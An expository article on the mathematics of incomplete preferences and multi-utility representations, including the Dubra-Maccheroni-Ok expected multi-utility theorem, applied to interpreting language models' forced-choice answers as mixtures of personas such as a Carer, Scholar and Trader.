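# Multi-utility representations of incomplete preferences and the reading of language models as mixtures of personas

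## What it means for preferences to be incomplete

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for at least one pair of options, it neither prefers one nor regards the two as equally good. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, describe a patient who must choose between two treatments. One is expected to extend her life by 20 years at 70 percent quality of life, the other by 15 years at 90 percent. She may understand both descriptions and still be unable to rank them. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first treatment and 13.5 for the second, but this is little help if she doubts that length and quality of life trade off at any fixed rate.

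Economists, mathematicians and philosophers have studied incomplete preferences since the 1960s. They have found that a set of utility functions, which are numerical scales of how good the options are, can describe many incomplete rankings. In such a description, one option ranks at least as high as another exactly when it scores at least as high on every scale in the set. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might have preferences with this structure because they learn from text by many people who disagree with one another, and can imitate many different characters, or personas. Whether this gives a model incomplete preferences or merely inconsistent answers depends partly on how those terms are defined and partly on the results of experiments.

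### Rankings with gaps

A preference, in the sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adopts, is a comparative evaluation that belongs to some agent, whether a single person or a group. The formal theory starts from one relation, written *x* ≽ *y*, which means that *x* is at least as good as *y* by the agent's lights. This preference relation can have three properties:

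- Reflexivity: every option is at least as good as itself.
- Transitivity: if *x* ≽ *y* and *y* ≽ *z*, then *x* ≽ *z*.
- Completeness: for any two options, *x* ≽ *y* or *y* ≽ *x*, or both.

A preorder is a reflexive, transitive relation. Textbook economics usually also assumes completeness, but a preorder may leave some pairs unranked. For any pair, ≽ may therefore hold in one direction, the other, both, or neither.

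| Is *x* ≽ *y*? | Is *y* ≽ *x*? | How the agent ranks the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for *x* |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for *y* |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference: the two are equally good |
| No | No | Incomparability: neither ranks as high as the other |

Completeness rules out only the bottom row, incomparability. This exclusion is easy to miss because people say "I have no preference" both when they are indifferent and when they cannot compare the options. The small-improvement test separates the two cases. If the patient were indifferent between the treatments, one extra week of life under the first would make it the better option, since any improvement breaks a tie. If the treatments are incomparable for her, she can agree that the extra week is an improvement and still be unable to rank the improved treatment against the other.

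A preference ranking can have gaps for several reasons. Sometimes the agent hasn't thought about a pair of options, and reflection would reveal a ranking that already existed. Sometimes reflection could lead to different rankings, and nothing determines in advance which one the agent will reach. Other pairs may stay unranked however long the agent thinks, because their good and bad points can't be measured on a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples are comparing the death of one friend with the death of two acquaintances, and the destruction of the pyramids at Giza with the extinction of the giant panda.

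Some philosophers doubt that options are ever incomparable in this sense. Their debate, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* surveys, is mostly about which things are better and only indirectly about what people prefer. One view is that a complete ranking exists but people do not know it. John Broome and others hold instead that "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is vague, so that in hard cases it is indeterminate whether one option is better than, worse than or exactly as good as the other. Ruth Chang argues that the options stand in a fourth positive relation, being "on a par". A preorder is compatible with all three views, because it records that neither option ranks at least as high as the other without specifying why. The ignorance view is a warning to anyone who studies preferences, because an agent that cannot report a ranking may still have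 one.

### Completeness as a rational ideal

A well-known argument for transitivity starts with a collector who prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. If she owns A, a dealer can offer her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She ends up with A again and 30 cents less.

Even theorists who built on completeness have doubted it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern expected utility theory, thought it "very dubious" whether an idealization that includes completeness is appropriate, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) granted that all the axioms of the theory are inaccurate as descriptions of real people, but completeness was the one he found "hard to accept even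 from the normative viewpoint", that is, as a standard for how people ought to reason. He objected that it requires a person to rank every pair of options, including highly hypothetical situations she will never face and problems so complex that she would rather make no decision. Declining to rank such a pair leaves her with fewer commitments but does not make her preferences contradictory.

The standard reply is that an agent has to act, and its choice determines what it prefers. The patient will start one treatment, start the other, or refuse both, and whichever she chooses is the option she prefers. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. On that definition, an agent that always chooses something can have few gaps in its preferences.

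A single choice reveals little about the ranking behind it. A patient who takes the first of two treatments may prefer it, be indifferent between them, or be unable to rank them. A person can also choose well without a full ranking. If she knows which of five objects is best, she can take it without comparing the other four. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) accept that decisions eventually have to be made, so they give the same person two relations: a possibly incomplete one for the preferences she could convince others are right, and a complete one for the choices she will eventually make. Someone with no information about which of two events will happen has no argument for betting on one rather than the other. If she has to decide anyway, she may treat the two bets as equivalent in the second relation, while the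 first leaves them unranked.

An observer can learn more from repeated choices. *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) disputes the common belief among economists that the preferences revealed by a person's choices must be complete, and shows that choice behavior can sometimes distinguish indecision from indifference. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) gives a simple example. Someone picks *x* over *y* half the time, picks *x* over *z* half the time, and always picks *y* over *z*. Indifference cannot explain this pattern, because a person who was indifferent between *x* and *y* and between *x* and *z* would, by transitivity, also be indifferent between *y* and *z*, and so would not always pick *y*. The pattern does fit a person who ranks *y* above *z* but cannot rank *x* against either of them.

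Someone with no gaps in her preferences can produce the same pattern. If she tosses a coin before each choice to pick between two complete rankings, one with *x* above *y* above *z* and the other with *y* above *z* above *x*, her choices will show exactly the same frequencies. So the pattern rules out indifference but doesn't establish incomparability. A weaker form of the reply from action still holds, namely that an observer who sees only choices can often explain them without supposing a gap.

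### Utility, lotteries and expected utility

A utility function *u* assigns a number to each option. It represents a ranking if *x* ≽ *y* holds exactly when *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*). For a finite set of options, such a function exists whenever the ranking is complete and transitive. No single function can represent an incomplete ranking this way, because any two numbers can be compared, so the function would rank every pair of options.

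A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to 1. An operation with a 90 percent chance of full recovery and a 10 percent chance of no effect is a lottery. A guaranteed outcome is also a lottery, with a single outcome that has probability 1.

The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ). An agent that follows expected utility theory ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when the first has at least as much expected utility as the second. The size of the differences between utilities now matters as well as their order, because it determines how much risk the agent will accept for a better prize.

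Aumann used an example to show how demanding completeness is. A person prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 percent chance of coffee and a 25 percent chance of tea. If the odds are reversed, she prefers the lottery, but she is unwilling to name the exact odds at which she would switch. Suppose coffee has a utility of 0 and tea a utility of 1. A lottery with probability *p* of tea then has expected utility *p*, and anyone with a single utility function must switch at exactly *p* = *u*(cocoa). Her two preferences place *u*(cocoa) between 0.25 and 0.75, and she says nothing more about its value. Aumann developed a version of expected utility theory that does not require her to pick an exact value, as completeness does.

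### How a language model answers a forced choice

A forced-choice question requires the respondent to pick one of the given options rather than abstain. Researchers rely heavily on such questions to study the preferences of language models, so it matters how the answers arise.

A language model produces text in units called tokens, each a word, part of a word, a number or a single character. Given a prompt, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure picks one token according to those probabilities, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. They told the models to respond with only the number 1 or 2, so each choice was a single token.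 They read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" before any sampling and rescaled them to add up to 1.

If those probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, a user who asks the question once will most likely get "1". A user who asks it a hundred times will get "1" about seventy times and "2" about thirty, even though the model and the question stay the same. A setting called temperature controls how closely the sampling follows the underlying probabilities, and at a very low temperature the less likely answer almost never appears. Changing the prompt, for instance by swapping the order of the two options, can shift the probabilities themselves.

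The forced-choice format leaves almost no room for a model to decline. In the moral comparisons, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave tokens such as "Both" and "Neither" some probability, but never more than 0.074 percent, and the rescaling discarded it. This does not show that the model had a ranking for every pair, because the prompt asked only for a number. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, report that language models frequently refuse to choose between two alternatives, especially in hard ethical cases, and may describe their choice as random. A forced choice reduces all of these responses to a "1" or a "2".

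It is also unclear whether these probabilities count as preferences. Wasson and colleagues call this an assumption, and point out that they took the model's first token, before any written reasoning that might have led it to a different conclusion. Chawla and colleagues use the word "preferences" only in an "as if" sense, meaning that the model behaves as though it were choosing according to one or more rankings, whatever the mechanism inside. That sense is enough for asking what structure the choices have.

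Suppose a model chooses A over B in 70 percent of runs. One explanation is that the model in effect has a single, complete ranking with A above B, and something like random error produces the opposite answer in the other 30 percent. Another is that the model has absorbed many points of view, or personas, each with its own coherent ranking. Each run draws on one of them, and 70 percent of the draws come from personas that rank A above B. Chawla and colleagues favor an explanation of this second kind because the training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values. If the personas really do disagree about A and B, then the ranking on which they all agree leaves that pair unranked, and this is where incomplete preferences might enter. Both explanations yield the same 70 percent for a single pair, so any test between them has to look at how choices among three or more options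 fit together.

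## Representing an incomplete ranking by several utility functions

Although no single utility function can represent a ranking with gaps, a set of functions can. A multi-utility representation of a preference relation ≽ is a set *U* of utility functions such that, for any two options *x* and *y*,

*x* ≽ *y* exactly when *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) for every *u* in *U*.

If one function in the set gives *x* the higher score and another gives *y* the higher score, *x* and *y* are incomparable. If every function scores them equally, the agent is indifferent between them. The agent strictly prefers *x* to *y* when no function gives *x* a lower score and at least one gives it a higher score.

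### Three personas and four options

Suppose that a language model can play three characters, a Carer, a Scholar and a Trader, who rate four options as follows.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Scholar | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Trader | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

All three put D last, but they agree on nothing else. The Scholar disagrees with the other two about A and B, the Trader about B and C, and the Carer about A and C. Their unanimity relation therefore ranks A, B and C above D and leaves those three incomparable with one another. *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* (Ok, 2002) treats such a set of scores as a single vector-valued utility function. Option A then has the utility (3, 1, 2) and B has (2, 3, 1), and one vector ranks at least as high as another when none of its entries is lower than the other's corresponding entry.

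The example passes the small-improvement test for incomparability. Suppose every persona rates A+, an improved version of A, half a point higher than A, giving it scores of 3.5, 1.5 and 2.5. All three prefer A+ to A, but the Scholar still rates B higher than A+, at 3, so A+ and B remain unranked.

A majority vote among the personas would put A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by two votes to one. Unanimity can't produce a cycle like this. If every function scores *x* at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*, then every function scores *x* at least as high as *z*. The ranking shared by all the utility functions in a set is therefore transitive, and it is also reflexive, since no option scores lower than itself, so it is a preorder.

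Only the order of each persona's scores matters here. The Carer could rate the options 100, 2, 1 and 0 without changing the relation. The gaps between scores would matter if the options were lotteries.

### Why every preorder has a representation

Conversely, every preorder has a set of utility functions that represents it exactly. Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon (*Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders*, 2015) credit this result to Evren and Ok (*On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, 2011). The proof uses one function for each option. For an option *z*, let *u_z*(*x*) be 1 if *x* ≽ *z*, and 0 otherwise. The claim is that *x* ≽ *y* exactly when *u_z*(*x*) ≥ *u_z*(*y*) for every *z*.

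Suppose first that *x* ≽ *y*, and take any *z*. If *u_z*(*y*) is 0, then *u_z*(*x*) cannot be lower. If *u_z*(*y*) is 1, then *y* ≽ *z*, and transitivity gives *x* ≽ *z*, so *u_z*(*x*) is 1. Either way, *u_z*(*x*) ≥ *u_z*(*y*).

Now suppose that *u_z*(*x*) ≥ *u_z*(*y*) for every *z*. Taking *z* = *y* gives *u_y*(*x*) ≥ *u_y*(*y*). By reflexivity *y* ≽ *y*, so *u_y*(*y*) is 1. Then *u_y*(*x*) must also be 1, so *x* ≽ *y*, which completes the proof.

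The argument uses transitivity once, reflexivity once and completeness nowhere. It also works for infinitely many options. Applied to the unanimity relation of the three personas, it produces these functions:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u_A* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *u_B* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *u_C* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *u_D* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row, *u_D*, is redundant because it is constant. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) observe in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by sets of scalar-valued functions* that one can always add a constant function to a representation, so one can also remove *u_D*. The other three functions represent exactly the same relation as the Carer, the Scholar and the Trader, even though they do not resemble those personas. An agent that followed *u_A* alone would be indifferent between B and D, while all three personas prefer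 B.

### Continuous utilities and finite sets of utilities

Pass-fail functions jump from 0 to 1. When options vary smoothly, as amounts of money or food do, economists usually want continuous functions, so that a tiny change in an option changes its utility only slightly. A preorder represented by continuous functions must be closed, which means that if *xₙ* ≽ *yₙ* for every *n*, and the two sequences converge to *x* and *y*, then *x* ≽ *y*. This is because each function scores every *xₙ* at least as high as *yₙ*, so by continuity it scores *x* at least as high as *y*.

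Closedness is also enough in many settings. Bosi and Herden (2015), in *On continuous multi-utility representations of semi-closed and closed preorders*, build on a theorem by Vladimir Levin. He showed that every closed preorder has a continuous representation on a large class of spaces, including Euclidean space, where each option is a list of quantities.

A weaker condition is upper semicontinuity, which allows utility to drop suddenly as one moves away from an option but not to rise suddenly. The pass-fail functions satisfy it whenever, for each *z*, the options at least as good as *z* form a closed set. Evren and Ok call the requirements for continuous and semicontinuous representations "surprisingly weak", except when the set of utility functions must be finite.

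Ok had earlier obtained finite representations for preferences that are "not too incomplete". *Maximal Elements of Preferences on Compact Spaces from Optimization of One-Way Utilities* (Bosi, Sbaiz and Zuanon, 2026) restates his condition as the requirement that every collection of mutually incomparable options be finite. Under mild assumptions about the space, an upper semicontinuous preorder that meets this condition can be represented by finitely many upper semicontinuous functions.

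The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, a shopper might rank one basket at least as high as another only if it contains at least as much bread and at least as much wine. She cannot compare two baskets if one has more bread and the other has more wine, and there are infinitely many such pairs. Two functions still represent her ranking, one for the amount of bread and one for the amount of wine.

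### The fewest rankings that will do

Mathematicians studied how many rankings are needed to represent a relation long before economists did. Dushnik and Miller (1941), in *Partially Ordered Sets*, worked with partial orders, which are preorders without ties between different options. They defined the dimension of a partial order as the smallest number of complete, tie-free rankings that agree on exactly the comparisons in that order. Such rankings always exist because, by a lemma of Edward Szpilrajn, if a partial order leaves *a* and *b* unranked, one can extend it to a complete ranking with *a* above *b*, and also to one with *b* above *a*. Collecting both extensions for every unranked pair gives a set of rankings that agree only on the original order. Donaldson and Weymark (1998), in *A quasiordering is the intersection of orderings*, extended the result to preorders with ties.

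The relation in the persona example has three unranked pairs, so this recipe calls for at most six rankings. In fact two are enough:

- A above B above C above D
- C above B above A above D

These two rankings disagree about every pair drawn from A, B and C, and both put D last, so the dimension is 2. Dushnik and Miller show that a partial order has dimension at most 2 exactly when one can order the pairs it leaves unranked, and only those pairs, to form a second partial order. In the example, A above B above C is one such order. Adding it to the original relation gives the first ranking, and adding its reverse gives the second.

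The first of the two rankings is the Carer's, and the second belongs to none of the personas. Dropping any persona from the original list of three would change the common ground, because the remaining two share a preference that all three do not. The Carer and the Scholar both prefer B to C, the Carer and the Trader both prefer A to B, and the Scholar and the Trader both prefer C to A. Each persona is therefore indispensable in that group of three, even though a different group of two has the same common ground.

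Other relations need more functions. An example that Dushnik and Miller stated in terms of sets works equally well with fruit. Take an apple, a banana and a cherry, and consider six baskets: three that hold a single fruit and three that hold two. A shopper prefers a basket to another if it contains everything in the other and more, and she ranks nothing else. She can't compare the apple alone with the banana and cherry together, so some function *u* in any representation must score the apple higher:

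*u*(apple) > *u*(banana and cherry) ≥ *u*(banana).

The same function cannot also score the banana above the apple and cherry together, because then *u*(banana) > *u*(apple and cherry) ≥ *u*(apple), and *u*(apple) would have to be greater than itself. So each fruit needs its own function, and the relation needs at least three. Three are enough if the first scores a basket 1 when it contains an apple and 0 otherwise, and the other two do the same for the banana and the cherry. The shopper then ranks one basket at least as high as another exactly when all three functions score it at least as high. With 50 kinds of fruit, the same argument shows that 50 functions are needed for just 100 options, namely the 50 single fruits and the 50 baskets that each lack exactly one kind.

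*Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings* (Candeal, 2024) gives two examples with this structure, one with six options and one with infinitely many. If there are infinitely many kinds of fruit, no finite set of functions can represent the shopper's ranking, but an infinite set of functions that take only the values 0 and 1 can. A partial order on a finite set of options always has a finite representation. A partial order on a countably infinite set has one exactly when there are finitely many complete rankings that all agree on its comparisons and on no others.

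On either kind of set, the smallest number of utility functions equals the dimension. A utility function may give two options the same value, but Candeal shows how to break such ties by using the other functions in a fixed rotation. Conversely, every complete ranking of countably many options has a utility function. In *The classification of preordered spaces in terms of monotones*, Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2022) therefore use the smallest number of functions to measure a preorder's complexity.

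### Summarizing an incomplete ranking in one number

A single utility function is sometimes more convenient than a set of them. A Richter-Peleg utility, also called a one-way utility, is a function *v* that preserves every ranking the agent has. If she strictly prefers *x* to *y*, then *v*(*x*) > *v*(*y*), and if she is indifferent, then *v*(*x*) = *v*(*y*). The converse need not hold. Marcel Richter studied such functions in 1966 and Bezalel Peleg in 1970, and Aumann had used the same idea for lotteries in 1962.

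The sum of the functions in a finite multi-utility representation is always a Richter-Peleg utility, as Bosi and colleagues explain. A strictly better option scores no lower on any function and higher on at least one, so its total is higher. In the persona example the totals are 6 for A, 6 for B, 6 for C and 0 for D. Anyone who saw only these totals might conclude that the agent was indifferent between A, B and C. Gorno and Monteiro (2025) stress in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* that when two options have the same value, one cannot tell from the function whether they are equally good or incomparable. Incomparable options can also have unequal values. The Carer's scores, for example, are also a Richter-Peleg utility for the relation, and they put A above B.

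Hack and colleagues describe a casino owner who wants games with outcomes that are as hard to predict as possible. Suppose one game has three outcomes with probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 percent, and another has three with probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 percent. A player with one guess wins the first game at most 50 percent of the time and the second at most 60 percent. With two guesses, the figures are 90 and 80 percent. The owner ranks one game above another only if it is at least as hard to predict with either number of guesses and harder with at least one of them, so she cannot rank these two. Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is a Richter-Peleg utility for her ranking. It is 1.36 bits for the first game and 1.37 for the second, so it ranks the second slightly higher.

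An owner who always picks the game with the highest entropy will never pick a game when a strictly better one is available. That is enough for many practical purposes. But McCarthy and colleagues point out that maximizing one function can miss some of the options that nothing else beats. In the persona example, maximizing the Carer's scores yields A and misses B and C.

Some preorders have no Richter-Peleg utility. One example is the complete ranking of a person who always puts health before wealth and uses wealth only to break ties, with both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. For each level of health *t*, a Richter-Peleg utility would have to give a higher number to *t* with full wealth than to *t* with none, which leaves an interval between the two numbers. The intervals for different levels of health could not overlap, so each would contain a different rational number. This is impossible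 because there are uncountably many levels of health but only countably many rational numbers. The pass-fail functions still represent this ranking, with one function for each combination of health and wealth.

### Many representations of the same relation

The existence proof assumes nothing about how an agent came to have its preferences, whether by imitating many authors or in some other way, so finding that a model's preferences have a multi-utility representation would be no evidence that the model contains inner characters. It would show only that the preferences are transitive, since reflexivity is trivial. *Representing preorders with injective monotones (2021)* similarly calls multi-utilities without further constraints "not very useful" for classifying preorders, because every preorder has one.

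One might object that *u_A*, *u_B* and *u_C* are artificial, and that a believable character would at least never be content with an option that everyone else rejects. Alcantud and colleagues study representations that meet this standard, in which every function is a Richter-Peleg utility. If an option maximizes any one of these functions, no other option beats it, so each function can describe what Özgür Evren calls a "possible self" of the agent. The Carer, the Scholar and the Trader all meet this standard.

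Every preorder on a finite or countable set of options has a representation that meets the stricter standard. One can build it by adding positive multiples of a single Richter-Peleg utility to the existing functions. In the example, adding 1 to the scores of A, B and C changes *u_A*'s ratings of A, B, C and D to 2, 1, 1 and 0. These ratings could belong to a devotee of A who likes B and C equally and puts D last. The same step produces devotees of B and C, and the three devotees agree on exactly what the original personas agree on.

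Even without ties, many different sets of characters fit the relation. Six tie-free rankings put D last, and they can form 63 different groups. A group reproduces the relation unless all its members agree about some pair among A, B and C, and 39 of the 63 groups meet this condition. Three of these contain only two rankings. In *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, Aryal (2025) avoids an arbitrary choice by taking every utility function compatible with the preferences. That set is unique, but in the example it contains the personas, the devotees, the pass-fail functions and the constant functions.

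A representation with few functions would be more informative. Preferences over 100 options can require 50 functions, so finding that three were enough for a model's preferences over that many options would be a substantive discovery. Even then, the functions might represent something other than characters, just as the shopper's functions represent amounts of bread and wine. The number of functions also need not match the number of personas, since two rankings can represent the same preferences as the three rankings of the Carer, the Scholar and the Trader.

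Researchers would get stronger evidence by fixing the utility functions in advance. They could ask the model to play each of the three personas, record its ratings, and only then examine its preferences when it isn't asked to play a persona. If those preferences are what the three personas agree on, the model should rank A, B and C above D and leave the other pairs unranked. A stable preference for A over B would count against that account. If researchers chose the functions afterwards, they could explain the same preference by dropping the Scholar.

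## Agreement about lotteries: the theorems of Aumann and of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok

When the options are lotteries, the gaps between each persona's scores matter as well as their order. Suppose the Carer rates A, B, C and D at (3, 2, 1, 0), the Scholar at (1, 3, 2, 0) and the Trader at (2, 1, 3, 0). Each compares B with a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and D otherwise. All three rate D at 0, so the gamble's expected utility for each persona is *p* times that persona's rating of A.

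| | Utility of B | Expected utility of the gamble | Rates B at least as high when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carer | 2 | 3*p* | *p* ≤ 2/3 |
| Scholar | 3 | *p* | always |
| Trader | 1 | 2*p* | *p* ≤ 1/2 |

All three rate B at least as high as the gamble exactly when *p* is at most 1/2. Above 1/2 the Trader prefers the gamble and the Scholar still prefers B, so the two options are incomparable. If the Carer rated A at 100 instead of 3, the limit on *p* would fall from 1/2 to 1/50.

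An expected multi-utility representation of a preference relation is a set *U* of utility functions such that, for any two lotteries *L* and *M*,

*L* ≽ *M* exactly when *E_L*(*u*) ≥ *E_M*(*u*) for every *u* in *U*,

where *E_L*(*u*) is the expected utility of *L* according to *u*. Every preorder has a multi-utility representation, but not every preorder on lotteries has one of this kind. The preferences must also satisfy two axioms.

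### Independence and continuity

For lotteries *L* and *N* and a number *t* between 0 and 1, the mixture *tL* + (1 − *t*)*N* is the lottery that gives *L* with probability *t* and *N* with probability 1 − *t*. The axioms are:

- Independence: if *L* ≽ *M*, then *tL* + (1 − *t*)*N* ≽ *tM* + (1 − *t*)*N* for every lottery *N* and every *t* strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if *Lₙ* ≽ *Mₙ* for every *n*, and the two sequences converge to *L* and *M*, then *L* ≽ *M*.

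Suppose an agent ranks B at least as high as A and is offered two bets on the same coin. Both give her C on tails, but on heads the first gives her B and the second gives her A. Independence requires her to rank the first bet at least as high as the second, since they differ only on heads, where the first gives her something at least as good.

Continuity is the closedness condition for preorders, applied to lotteries. It rules out absolute priorities. Suppose an agent always picks the lottery with the smaller chance of D, and breaks ties by picking the one with the larger chance of A. She prefers a lottery with a 0.9 percent chance of D and otherwise B to one with a 1 percent chance of D and otherwise A. She has the same preference if the first lottery's chance of D is 0.99 percent, or 0.999 percent, and so on. In the limit both lotteries have a 1 percent chance of D, and she prefers the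 one with A. Her preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, but they have no expected multi-utility representation.

Any preferences over a finite list of prizes that have such a representation satisfy both axioms. For every function in the set, mixing *L* and *M* with the same *N* shrinks the difference in their expected utilities by the factor *t* without changing its sign. If one expected utility is at least as high as another throughout a sequence, it is also at least as high in the limit.

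### Aumann's one-way utility

Aumann kept independence, dropped completeness and assumed a weaker form of continuity. As McCarthy and colleagues state this continuity condition, if an agent strictly prefers a mixture of *L* and *M* to *N* whenever the mixture gives *L* some chance, then she does not strictly prefer *N* to *M*. For a finite list of prizes, these assumptions guarantee a utility function *u* whose expected value is a Richter-Peleg utility for the lotteries. That is, *E_L*(*u*) > *E_M*(*u*) if the agent strictly prefers *L* to *M*, and the two are equal if she is indifferent.

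As with options that involve no risk, one cannot recover the preferences from such a function. In Aumann's example of cocoa, coffee and tea, with coffee at 0 and tea at 1, utilities of 0.3 and 0.4 for cocoa are both consistent with the drinker's stated preferences. But the first ranks cocoa below a 35 percent chance of tea and otherwise coffee, while the second ranks it above.

Aumann published a correction in 1964 because Theorem B of his original paper was false as stated. The theorem held for preferences defined by finitely many linear functions or under stronger continuity assumptions, and Theorem C needed a corresponding change. Theorem A was the existence result. Herzberg's *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (2009) extended it to agents with absolute priorities by replacing the single utility number with a list of numbers, in which a later entry counts only when all earlier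 entries are tied.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had instead suggested that without completeness one would arrive at "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they never published the details. Aumann guessed that they had in mind a mapping from lotteries to lists of numbers, and wrote that he did not see how to work it out.

### The theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok found a way to do it in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2001). Their theorem, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2004, is as follows.

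Let *X* be a compact metric space of prizes, and let ≽ be a preorder on the set of lotteries over *X*. Then ≽ satisfies independence and continuity if and only if there is a closed convex set *U* of continuous utility functions on *X* such that, for all lotteries *L* and *M*, *L* ≽ *M* exactly when *E_L*(*u*) ≥ *E_M*(*u*) for every *u* in *U*.

A metric space is a set with a distance between any two of its points. It is compact if every sequence of points has a subsequence that converges to a point in the set. Any finite set of prizes is compact, and so is the set of sums of money from 0 to 1 million dollars, but the set of sums with no upper limit is not. Lotteries here include continuous distributions over prizes, and a sequence of lotteries converges to *L* when the expected value of every continuous function of the prize converges to its expected value under *L*. With finitely many prizes,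 this means that the probability of each prize converges.

We can always make *U* closed and convex by adding averages and limits of its functions, because this doesn't change the ranking on which they agree. Sometimes *U* has to be infinite, as it does for stochastic dominance. One lottery over sums of money stochastically dominates another if, for every sum, it gives at least as high a chance of winning that much or more. This holds exactly when everyone who never prefers less money to more, whatever their attitude to risk, likes the first lottery at least as much as the second.

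### The cone of improvements

Manolo (2002), a version of the same paper under a pseudonym, gives the full proof, which uses exchanges of probability instead of lotteries. An exchange lists the changes in the probabilities of the prizes when *L* replaces *M*, and these changes add up to zero. In the persona example, let *a*, *b* and *c* be the changes for A, B and C, so the change for D is −(*a* + *b* + *c*). Replacing the gamble on A with B, for example, is the exchange (−*p*, 1, 0).

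The proof first shows that if the agent accepts an exchange once, she accepts it from any starting lottery and on any scale. ("Accepts" means that she ranks the new lottery at least as high as the old one.) The key step is to cancel whatever two mixtures have in common. Suppose that ½*L* + ½*N* ≽ ½*M* + ½*N*. By independence, one can mix both sides with *L*, which gives

⅔*L* + ⅓*N* ≽ ⅓*L* + ⅓*M* + ⅓*N*,

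or with *M*, which gives

⅓*L* + ⅓*M* + ⅓*N* ≽ ⅔*M* + ⅓*N*.

By transitivity, ⅔*L* + ⅓*N* ≽ ⅔*M* + ⅓*N*. The shares of *L* and *M* have grown from 1/2 to 2/3. Repeating the argument raises them to 4/5, then 8/9, and so on toward 1. By continuity, *L* ≽ *M*.

Now collect all the exchanges that the agent accepts, together with all their positive multiples. Adding two of them gives another exchange that she accepts, so they form a convex cone. For the three personas, the cone contains the exchanges that satisfy

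- 3*a* + 2*b* + *c* ≥ 0 (Carer),
- *a* + 3*b* + 2*c* ≥ 0 (Scholar),
- 2*a* + *b* + 3*c* ≥ 0 (Trader).

In three dimensions this is a cone with its tip at the origin and three flat sides, one for each persona. The exchange (−*p*, 1, 0) is inside the cone when *p* is below 1/2, on the Trader's flat side when *p* is 1/2, and outside the cone when *p* is larger.

Next, we show that the cone is closed, so that a limit of acceptable exchanges is itself acceptable. This step requires compactness, which guarantees that every sequence of lotteries has a convergent subsequence.

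Finally, suppose that *L* does not rank at least as high as *M*, so the exchange *L* − *M* lies outside the cone. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there is a flat surface through the origin with the whole cone on one side, or touching it, and *L* − *M* strictly on the other. The surface corresponds to a list of numbers *v*(*x*), one for each prize *x*. If we multiply the change in each prize's probability by *v*(*x*) and add the results, the total is at least 0 for every exchange in the cone and negative for *L* − *M*.

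This total is the change in expected utility when *v* is the utility function. So *v* is consistent with every ranking the agent has, and it also puts *M* strictly above *L*. Let *U* contain all the continuous functions whose totals are at least 0 on the whole cone. Then *L* ≽ *M* exactly when every function in *U* gives *L* at least as much expected utility as *M*.

Aumann had already studied this cone, and the first observations in the argument come from an unpublished 1998 paper by Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells. The proof builds the utility functions from the agent's preferences alone, as the pass-fail construction does for options without risk.

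### What the preferences reveal about the personas

Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences over lotteries. The closed convex cone generated by a set *U* and the constants contains every function obtained by multiplying members of *U* by non-negative numbers, adding the results together, adding a constant and taking limits. The uniqueness theorem in Manolo states that two sets of bounded continuous functions represent the same preferences exactly when this cone is the same for both. If *U* contains a single function *u*, the cone consists of the functions *ku* + *m* with *k* ≥ 0, and the theorem reduces to the familiar fact that expected utility theory fixes a utility function except for its zero and unit.

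The proof again uses a separating hyperplane, this time in the space of utility functions. If a function *v* lies outside the cone that *U* generates, there are two lotteries such that the first has strictly higher expected utility under *v*, while the second has at least as high an expected utility as the first under every function in *U*. Adding *v* to *U* would therefore change the preferences.

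A persona whose utilities lie inside the cone cannot be detected from the model's preferences. Suppose the model can also play a fourth persona, who rates A, B, C and D at (2, 2, 2, 0). These are the averages of the other three personas' ratings, so the fourth persona's expected utility for any lottery is the average of theirs. Whenever the other three rate *L* at least as high as *M*, so does the fourth. Adding this persona therefore leaves every comparison unchanged, including the limit of 1/2. The same is true of any other weighted average, so the preferences do not determine how many personas the model can play.

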